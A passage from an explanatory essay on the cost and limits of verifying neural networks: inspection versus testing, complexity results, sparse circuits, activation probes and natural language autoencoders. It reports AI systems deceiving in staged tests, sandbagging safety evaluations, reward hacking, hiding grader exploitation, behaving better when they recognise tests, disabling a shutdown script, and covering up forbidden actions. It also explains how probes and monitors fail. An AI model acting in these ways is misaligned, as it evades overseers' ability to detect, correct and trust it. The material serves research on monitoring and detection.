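Suppose, for illustration, that finding a mechanism costs $200,000, testing a case costs 5 cents and checking a case internally costs 1 cent. Inspection becomes cheaper than testing after 200,000 / 0.04, or five million cases. By the rule of three, five million tests without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of about six in ten million. If a verifier needs only a weaker bound than that, testing is cheaper. A bound of one in a billion requires three billion cases, which would cost $150 million by testing or about $30 million by inspection.

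Now suppose the network is an agent whose tasks take an hour, so that a test costs $5 and an internal check $1. The break-even point falls to 50,000 cases, which corresponds to a bound of six in 100,000. Inspection would therefore be more attractive for agents than for chatbots if F stayed the same, but F is probably higher for agents, because an hour of an agent's behaviour is likely to involve many more mechanisms than a single answer does.

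The formula compares only money, so it leaves out things that a proof can establish but sampling cannot, such as how the network responds to a secret string that an attacker has chosen. A verifier worried about such strings might pay for inspection well below the break-even point.

Developers also update their models often. Suppose a developer releases V versions, and that finding the mechanism again in each new version costs a fraction r of the original F. The break-even number of cases per version is then

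F × (1 + (V − 1) × r) / (V × (t − c)).

Over ten versions, the five million cases in the first example fall to an average of 1.4 million per version if r = 0.2, but stay at five million if r = 1, because each update then means starting again.

Two studies of toy networks give hints about r. Gross and colleagues worked out one set of proof strategies for Max-of-K and applied it to 151 separately trained networks, so r was close to zero. But Wu and colleagues' proof for networks that combine permutations often failed because a network had learned something that did not fit the explanation. Both studies compared networks trained from different random starting points. Updating an existing model changes the weights less, so the model's mechanisms may be more likely to survive.

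### Networks with a few hundred weights

F is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because for most networks nobody has finished finding the mechanism. The clearest evidence comes from a collection of tiny trained models built by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) offers these models to other researchers as a challenge. They have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 weights. The next largest that ARC studied seriously has 432, and its researchers did not fully understand it.

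Both belong to a family of models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each is a recurrent network, which reads the list one number at a time and keeps a running record in d hidden units. At each step it computes

new record = ReLU(A × old record + B × new number),

where A and B are tables of weights. After the last number, a third table turns the record into a score for each of the n positions, and the highest score is the network's answer. The three tables hold d² + d + n·d weights in total, which comes to 10 for two units and two numbers, 32 for four units and three numbers, and 432 for 16 units and ten numbers.

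ARC's *AlgZoo* treats an explanation of such a network as a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, and grades the estimate in two ways. The practical test is whether the estimate's squared error is as small as that of random sampling with the same amount of computation. The stricter test uses surprise accounting, and "full understanding" means that the total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights.

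The 10-weight network passes both tests. With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, and the network gets it wrong about once in 13,000 lists. The possible pairs (x₀, x₁) form a plane, which the ReLUs divide into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four wedges, the correct one of these coefficients is larger, which is enough to make the network always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer should change. For the network to be always right there, the coefficients would have to be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2^11. The network therefore fails only in a thin sliver beside the line, about 1/(2π × 2^11) of the plane, or one part in 13,000.

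This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well. The surprise is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four wedges and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly needed about that much optimisation to produce the network.

Checking the wedges one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps the network takes. For the 32-weight network, which is right 98.5% of the time, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. Their estimate roughly matches the result from sampling, but they are less sure that they fully understand this network.

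The 432-weight network makes up to 160 on-or-off choices as it reads ten numbers (16 units at each of ten steps), so checking every combination is infeasible. ARC's researchers looked for features instead. They found one unit that holds the largest of the numbers before the latest, and another that holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. A third holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest one. Two more compute the largest number with one particular earlier entry left out, minus the latest number. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out an entry changes the maximum only if that entry was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. Using this idea, the researchers built a 22-unit network by hand that gets 99% of lists right, compared with 95.3% for the trained network.

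But a good design for the task doesn't explain the trained network. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to units in their own design. Their descriptions of the five units they did understand are approximate, and they couldn't account for the errors. They never adequately estimated the network's accuracy, and ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. Volunteers soon described more of its units, but several months later Christiano still spoke of explaining AlgZoo as a future milestone.

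The work needed to explain a network with 432 weights can't simply be scaled up in proportion to estimate the work for one with billions. ARC sets an unusually high standard, and a verifier who needs one narrow property may not have to explain the whole network. Still, large language models can easily do the task this network does. If people can't yet explain why this network is right 95.3% of the time, any estimate of F for a large model deserves little confidence.

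### What complexity theory rules out

A better idea may be enough to find the mechanism in the 432-weight network. Complexity theory deals with whether any method could work quickly on every network, including networks designed to be difficult.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a property means determining whether any input in a stated set makes the network produce a forbidden output. Once the verifier fixes which ReLUs are on and which are off (returning zero), the network is a linear function and the check is easy, but n units can have up to 2^n combinations of states. NP-complete problems are equally hard in the sense that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. A ReLU network can imitate a logical formula, with units standing for its ANDs and ORs, so a fast check that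 worked on every network could also be used to determine quickly whether a given formula can be true.

A single input can prove that a network is able to produce a forbidden output, and anyone can check this by running the network on that input. A certificate has to prove that no such input exists. Most theorists believe that for some networks this has no short proof, so their certificates would be hard to check as well as hard to find.

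The same problem arises with circuits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) classifies many versions of the search for a circuit by computational difficulty. One version is to decide whether a circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output on one input. This is NP-complete, so such a circuit is hard to find but easy to check by running it. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem moves up a level in the polynomial hierarchy, to Σ₂ᵖ, because checking a proposed circuit then means ruling out a disagreement on every possible input. Several versions remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough.

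All these results are conditional, because nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lack fast solutions. The usual assumption is P ≠ NP, under which no method solves them in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Some results elsewhere in computer science rely on stronger assumptions, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from three-part clauses can be made true.

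In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in a Computational Complexity blog post, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For large n, the exponent is roughly n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is a separate refutation, also by an AI model. Both proofs have computer-checked versions.

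The hardness results for neural networks mostly survive, because they never needed ETH.

| Claim | What it assumes | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method checks every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| No polynomial-time method finds the smallest matching circuit in every network | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Searching for a circuit with k components stays hard even when k is small | FPT ≠ W[1] | Still open, with less support |
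| These problems need 2^(cn) steps in the worst case | ETH | No longer supported |

The third row concerns the search for a set of k components in a network of n. Trying every such set takes about n^k steps. Adolfi and colleagues show that, for several versions of the problem, no method can keep the power of n fixed and let k affect only a constant factor unless two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], are the same. ETH implied that these classes differ. Its refutation removes that argument but does not show that they are the same.

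The new algorithm also won't speed up any solver that people use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that, with OpenAI's choice of parameters, the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Why trained networks may be easier

A worst-case theorem implies that every fast method fails on some networks, though training may rarely produce them. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. In principle, the solver might have had to check 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. But it proved several properties, for example that the system never reports the sky as clear when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

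The solver postpones the on-or-off choices as long as it can. It starts with values that may break some of the rules (for instance, a unit's output may not match its input) and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only if the repairs for some unit keep failing. Many units never needed a split, so the solver could ignore them.

Adolfi and colleagues found that some less demanding versions of the circuit problem can be solved quickly. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's output and contains at least one component it cannot do without. A verifier can list the components in any order and consider removing them one by one, without putting any back. The whole network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so some removal along the list must break it. A binary search, which halves the stretch of list under consideration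 with each test, finds such a removal in about 20 tests for a million components. The components left just before that removal form the circuit. Many of them may be useless, so the circuit might not help anyone write a short proof.

The theorems also concern how difficulty grows with size, not how difficult any particular network is to explain. A network in AlgZoo with only 432 weights is hard to explain in practice, though no theorem predicts that it should be.

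### Replacement networks and attribution graphs

Researchers who study large models rarely work with the raw weights. They first need a replacement network, whose features are easier to read, and then they have to interpret it. Training these networks can take a lot of computation. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for models with up to 27 billion weights, took more than a fifth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Anyone who studies the same models can reuse the collection, but a new model needs new replacement networks or at least a check that the old ones still fit.

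In 2025 Anthropic used replacement networks to draw attribution graphs. Each graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. At that rate, a success takes about four attempts on average. The prompts on which the method fails may also differ from those on which it succeeds, so a verifier can't treat the successes as a fair sample of the model's behaviour.

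Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that connections averaged over all prompts are noisy, so researchers have to trace each prompt separately to get a clean circuit. The graphs also don't fully explain why an attention head attends to one token and not another. If each prompt needs its own analysis, most of the cost of finding the mechanism recurs with every case and belongs in c. An expert's time costs far more than one run of the model, so c is then larger than t and inspection never breaks even. A single graph can still reveal a mechanism that nobody suspected.

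### Training a network to have simple circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make mechanisms easier to find by training transformers in which most weights are zero. In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. The researchers set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained.

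The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else was frozen at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. Deleting the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact ruined performance, so the models did depend on these parts.

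The researchers then worked out three of the circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time, which is one of the few direct measurements of how long it takes to find a mechanism. At that rate, a thousand behaviours would take a thousand working days, or about four years for one person, even if all were as simple as closing a quotation mark.

The money spent on finding one of the circuits helped researchers predict a failure that tests on short lists would have missed. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model undercount the open brackets. When the researchers tested this, the complete model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

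Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The developer pays for the extra computation every time someone uses the model, so a request that costs one cent to answer with an ordinary model would cost one to ten dollars with a sparse one. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The extra expense might be acceptable for a small component with a critical job, such as deciding whether to open a valve.

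For existing models, researchers have proposed training a sparse model alongside the ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's feature for quotation marks and carried the change across the bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other type of mark. A second test, on line endings, had a weaker effect. They suggest training sparse models this way for a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception. This would take less work than covering all inputs, but the verifier would still have to show that the sparse model agrees with the real one, which is the problem of faithfulness again.

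A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This affects how much work it takes to find a mechanism, because a program can go through weights one at a time without anyone first choosing a behaviour to study.

### Cheaper searches and AI agents

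Work in 2026 has reduced the computation needed for parts of the search. Most automated methods find circuits by changing one part of the network after another and observing the output. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) instead infers the connections statistically from recorded activations. The computation this requires grows with roughly the square of the number of places examined in the network, so which approach requires less depends on how much of the network the researcher wants to cover.

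*MechRL* (2026) describes circuit discovery as "automated, but not amortised", because existing methods start from scratch for every new behaviour. It instead uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove connections from a network, with a reward for keeping the circuit faithful. After training on many behaviours, the agent could find circuits for behaviours it had not been trained on. The developer does a large amount of work once, to train the agent, and a small amount for each further circuit. If the agent also worked on updated versions of a model, it would lower r in the formula above.

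Both methods locate circuits, but someone still has to work out what the parts do. This step took a day in the OpenAI study, and language-model agents are beginning to do it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that selects features by itself, proposes an explanation for each and repeatedly refines it. Barez and colleagues list automation as one of six directions for research on network internals, and discuss guardrails for it. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to automation is a lack of good units for describing computations, which sparse circuits might supply.

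An agent can write an explanation with little effort, but establishing whether to trust it can take a lot of work. Faithfulness scores can favour the wrong circuit, and an agent rewarded for a high score could easily find such circuits. The refutations of ETH suggest a better approach, because AI models did the difficult search and a proof checker could confirm the result without relying on them. Compact proofs would allow the same division of labour for neural networks, at least where such proofs exist.

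AlgZoo offers a similar target, Hilton's challenge to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy as closely as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A program scores each attempt by adding random noise to the weights to make many copies with different accuracies, then comparing the method's estimates with the true figures. An agent could make thousands of attempts without a person reading any of its explanations.

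## Cheap monitors that read activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. Using one doesn't require explaining how the network works, which experts can fail to do even for a tiny network. The network computes those activations anyway while it answers, so running the probe adds very little computation.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind is a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of activations, h. The probe turns one such list into a single number:

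p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation in h, and w · h is the sum of each activation times its weight. The constant b shifts this sum, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. People read p as the probability that the property is present.

To train the probe, researchers collect responses and label each one y = 1 if it has the property and y = 0 if it doesn't. They run the network on these responses, save the activations from a chosen layer, and search for the w and b that minimise

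−Σ [y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)],

usually with a penalty on large weights. The sum is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong label. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. An even simpler method, difference in means, takes the average activations of the examples with the property, subtracts the average of those without it, and uses the result as w. Either way, someone then has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, for example the score that only 1% of ordinary, harmless responses exceed.

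Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, has 4,096 activations per token in each layer. A linear probe reading one layer therefore needs about 4,096 multiplications per token. A second model of the same size reading the same text needs about eight billion, or two million times as many. A monitor with 80 million weights would still need about 20,000 times as many as the probe.

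### Predicting whether an answer is right

Probes are convenient to test on mathematics because a program can label answers as right or wrong. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier called LiLaVe to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B had solved a problem correctly. They used about 5,000 of the model's answers for each kind of problem. They took the activations from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens, scored each of these 80 lists separately, and averaged the scores. LiLaVe is a set of decision trees, and it consistently outperformed a linear probe in their comparison.

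The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They compared LiLaVe with the model's own confidence rating from 1 to 10, and with two judge models that other researchers had made by training Llama 3.1 8B on more than 250,000 examples each.

| Problems | LiLaVe | Model's own rating | First judge model | Second judge model |
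|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| The same, reworded from templates | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The same, with two extra conditions | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe did about as well as the judge models with far less computation. A judge model took nearly 20 minutes to score 1,319 saved answers on a powerful graphics processor, while LiLaVe took about 3.4 seconds on a laptop, roughly 350 times faster. These times exclude generating the answers and extracting the activations, and Piotrowski and colleagues warn that extraction can slow a real system considerably. If a judge is as large as the model it judges, replacing it with a probe at most halves the total computation for generating and judging answers.

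An alarm with an AUC of 0.93 can still flag many right answers. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.93, a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong answers also flags about 33% of the right ones. With an AUC of 0.86, that figure rises to about 55%. Catching 95% of the wrong answers while flagging only 1% of the right ones would require an AUC of about 0.998.

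A noisy score is still useful when a false alarm does little harm. Telling the model that its solution was wrong and asking for a new one fixed some mistakes but made so many correct answers wrong that accuracy fell by 15 to 30 percentage points. Doing this only when LiLaVe's score was low raised accuracy, substantially on two of the four sets of problems and slightly on the others.

One of the smaller experiments suggests that LiLaVe's signal is also present in the activations of a model that didn't write the answer. The researchers gave Llama answers written by a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, and scored the activations Llama produced while processing them. On competition mathematics, this gave an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for scoring Phi's own activations. An outside verifier could therefore run this kind of check without access to the internals of the model being checked. But a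 probe that works nearly as well on another model's activations may be detecting only features of the text, in which case it would miss anything the original model computed but didn't write down.

### Looking at the circuit behind each step

Another check, which takes more compute, traces how the network's features influenced one another. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) replaced the layers of neurons in a Llama model with transcoders, which are networks trained to stand in for those layers, and drew an attribution graph of these influences for each step of the model's written reasoning. It then summarised each graph's structure, such as how densely its features connect, and trained a classifier on the summaries to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

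The graphs contained a strong signal of error and some indication of what had gone wrong. The researchers corrected faulty steps by changing individual transcoder features that the analysis identified. They could not have worked out how to do this from a probe's score alone. The signs of error differed a great deal between kinds of task, though, so a classifier for arithmetic errors is of little use for detecting errors in logic. The method also needs a transcoder for every layer and a new graph for every step, so it may be worth using on a few important answers but would be hard to run on everything a heavily used model writes.

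### Probes for deception and cheating

Deception is harder to label than arithmetic, so researchers usually stage it. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They made one set of training examples by telling the model to be honest or to deceive, and another from simple role-play. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test, and found AUCs from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses, but the researchers judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

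More recent work has turned to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score on a task through a shortcut its developers didn't intend, such as copying the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a probe that uses difference in means on simple, artificial code examples. To check what the resulting direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet text that activates it most. They found passages about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image.

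Goodfire reports that the probes catch cases of reward hacking that a second model misses when it reads the chain of thought, and that they work well on examples unlike those they were trained on. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. It also defines reward hacking broadly, to include reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a memorised solution. By that definition, three leading open models hacked in 50% to 96% of their attempts at three common benchmarks.

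The volume of text is a good reason to want such probes. Anthropic's investigation of its models' cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. People can't read that many, and having a second model read them all is slow and expensive.

### Why an alarm is not a certificate

Suppose a probe performs much like the deception probe, catching 95% of bad responses and raising a false alarm on 1% of good ones. If one response in 100,000 is bad, ten million responses include 100 bad ones, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 good ones, or about 100,000, so only about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

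In general, if a fraction π of responses are bad, the probe catches a fraction d of them, and it flags a fraction f of the good ones, then

share of alarms that are real = π × d / (π × d + (1 − π) × f).

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, f would have to fall to about one in 105,000. If half of all responses were bad, however, about 99% of the same probe's alarms would be real. A probe can therefore work very well for finding reward hacking during training but be nearly useless, on its own, for finding rare deception in ordinary users' conversations.

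An operator can reduce the number of false alarms by sending only the flagged responses to a second, more expensive monitor, which then has to examine only about 1% of the traffic. If the second monitor also catches 95% of bad responses and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and its mistakes are independent of the probe's, about 90 real alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, which a small team could read. But the mistakes may not be independent, since a short story about a liar could set off both monitors. The second monitor also never sees the five bad responses that the probe missed.

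Blocking every flagged response would cut the rate of bad responses that reach users from one in 100,000 to about one in two million. This resembles the kind of bound a certificate provides, but it depends entirely on the 95% detection rate, which researchers measured on deception they had staged. Other kinds of deception might not show up in the direction the probe measures, and nobody would notice, because missed cases raise no alarm. A verifier could confirm a low false alarm rate fairly easily by running the probe on harmless responses, which are plentiful, but confirming the detection rate would require a representative sample of the real deceptions the probe is supposed to find.

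The experiments with LiLaVe show that a detection rate can transfer badly. Piotrowski and colleagues trained the classifier on one kind of problem and tested it on others. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

| Trained on | Tested on school mathematics | Tested on linear equations | Tested on competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Linear equations | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
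| Competition mathematics | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The classifier trained on competition problems scored 0.88 on new problems of the same kind but only 0.53 on linear equations, barely better than guessing. The one trained on school problems transferred well to both other kinds. A verifier could not have worked out which of the two to trust from their scores on familiar problems. All three kinds are mathematics with answers a program can check, and the step from staged deception to real deception could easily be larger than the step between them.

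*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes built on the readable features of a sparse autoencoder generally did not hold up better on unfamiliar inputs than ordinary probes, although Google DeepMind's interpretability team had predicted they would. The paper also describes how a lie detector can do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception if it responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now.

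A monitor can also become less reliable when developers use it to choose what a model does. Piotrowski and colleagues generated up to 16 answers to each question and kept the one LiLaVe scored highest. With many answers to choose from, this did worse than taking the most common answer, perhaps because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that LiLaVe scores highly. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the training rewards whatever keeps the monitor's score low, including bad behaviour that the monitor doesn't detect.

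Probes are therefore much better at showing that a problem exists than at ruling one out. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, has made the same point about interpretability in general. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little."

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Investigators often don't know what to look for and would like to read whatever the activations contain. In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced a method for this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026).

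A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One of them, the verbaliser, receives the activations h from a single token and writes a description z in ordinary English. The other, the reconstructor, receives only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average of

|h − reconstruction from z|²,

so the verbaliser earns a higher reward when its description contains enough information to rebuild the activations. The researchers first train both models on summaries of text, because otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense. At that stage the reconstruction accounts for about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. By the end of training it accounts for 60% to 80%.

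The reward doesn't require z to be true or even readable. The two models could have developed a private code, so the researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions have helped explain some odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found some. In another case, testers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer,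 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

Changing a description can also change what the model does. When the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the activations. When the added difference was large enough, the rhyme changed about half the time.

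The hardest test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that graded it, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents describing a fictional study at Oxford. An AI agent had to find the root cause of the model's behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any of the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably done. Typically, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and read the autoencoder's descriptions, which identified this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they had features for individual quirks but none for the idea that connected them.

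This success had limits. Agents that could search the invented documents directly did well without the autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on a later layer didn't reveal the root cause, though its output often mentioned particular quirks. Even an autoencoder trained on the right layer didn't help agents find more of the individual quirks.

The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. False claims remained common throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model was reading. An overseer mainly needs claims about what the model is thinking, which can't be checked against the text.

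The researchers did test one such claim indirectly, by looking for signs that the model suspected it was being evaluated. They counted a transcript if the description for any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote down any suspicion. The rate fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as it should if the descriptions track something real. In one evaluation, however, the method found less suspicion than the model had written down, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

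Describing the activations at every token would take a lot of compute. The verbaliser is as large as the model under study, and each description can run to nearly 500 tokens. Describing the activations at 50 tokens can mean generating up to 25,000 tokens, many times the length of a typical answer. The researchers use the method to form hypotheses, which they then check by other means. A probe needs far less compute to monitor all of a model's traffic.

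### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's team and Anthropic's both used to aim for a full account of how a network works, which is closer to what a certificate needs. In December 2025, Google's team announced that it had given up this aim in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues write that the progress of ambitious work, including their own, had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders still left a large error that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts take over, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Somani's work on quotation marks ran into the same problem. The behaviour that worries people now involves agents, tools and long chains of reasoning, where most existing techniques struggle.

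When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests had dropped to zero because the model had become much better at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. This simple method did not require them to understand the mechanism. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them.

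Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measurable task connected to safety and try the easiest method first, even if it ignores the model's internals. In one of their studies, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Reading its chain of thought suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

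By December 2026, when Anthropic's team explained its change of priorities, that kind of reading had become less dependable. Lindsey gives this as a reason for the change, because it makes monitors that read activations more urgent. Anthropic has also had incidents to investigate, including attacks on real people's systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

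The two teams reached similar positions for partly opposite reasons. Google's researchers found that they could often do without the internals, whereas Anthropic's researchers expect to need them more and can't wait until they fully understand them.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the study on sparse transformers, replied to the turn away from full understanding with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial understanding to finding a fault in a program by adding lines that print out values, which often takes many experiments. Full understanding is more like using a debugger, which stops the program and shows its whole state. Understanding the mechanism should help most when rival explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they may when the question is whether a model is scheming. Gao also points to steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and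 more faithful. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet", with a long way to go before it explains the most powerful models.

However, it isn't clear what full understanding would mean, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. A more modest aim is for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of even one answer, they would have to rule out interference from the rest of the network, as a compact proof must. If a well-supported guess is enough, the ambitious programme looks much like the pragmatic one.

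*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique on an effective altruism forum, argues that the pragmatic programme judges everything by performance on tasks, and so favours whatever beats the simple methods, whether or not it produces any understanding. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example, since nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description. The objection is fair if the aim is to certify a network's behaviour, but it matters less to an investigator who uses the descriptions only as leads.

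Nanda and colleagues still see ambitious work as "one bet among several", and they want researchers to judge it, like any other work, by its results on tasks. A certificate could meet that demand, because anyone can compare a proven bound on accuracy with the true figure. The same goes for the estimate required in ARC's AlgZoo challenge. But those results so far come from toy networks, and the Google team wants a more convincing argument than usual before it accepts that such work will help with real ones.

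## The objection that emergent capabilities resist circuit descriptions

Gao and Nanda disagree about how much effort researchers should put into finding mechanisms in large models. Some critics doubt that such mechanisms exist. They think a large model's most important capabilities are emergent, so nobody will manage to write them down as circuits. People use "emergent" in at least three senses in this debate, and the objection is much more convincing in some than in others.

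### Three senses of emergence

In research on language models, "emergence" usually means a sudden improvement. Wei, Tay and colleagues introduced this use in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), where they called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that most of the roughly 100 papers surveyed in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) use the word this way.

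Physicists usually use "emergence" in the sense of Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could in practice work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. New regularities appear at larger scales, and describing them requires new concepts. Krakauer and colleagues give a more precise definition, which does not require a sudden change. They say a system has an emergent property only if a new, shorter description still predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer predicting how water flows through a pipe uses a few bulk quantities such as pressure and ignores the positions of the molecules.

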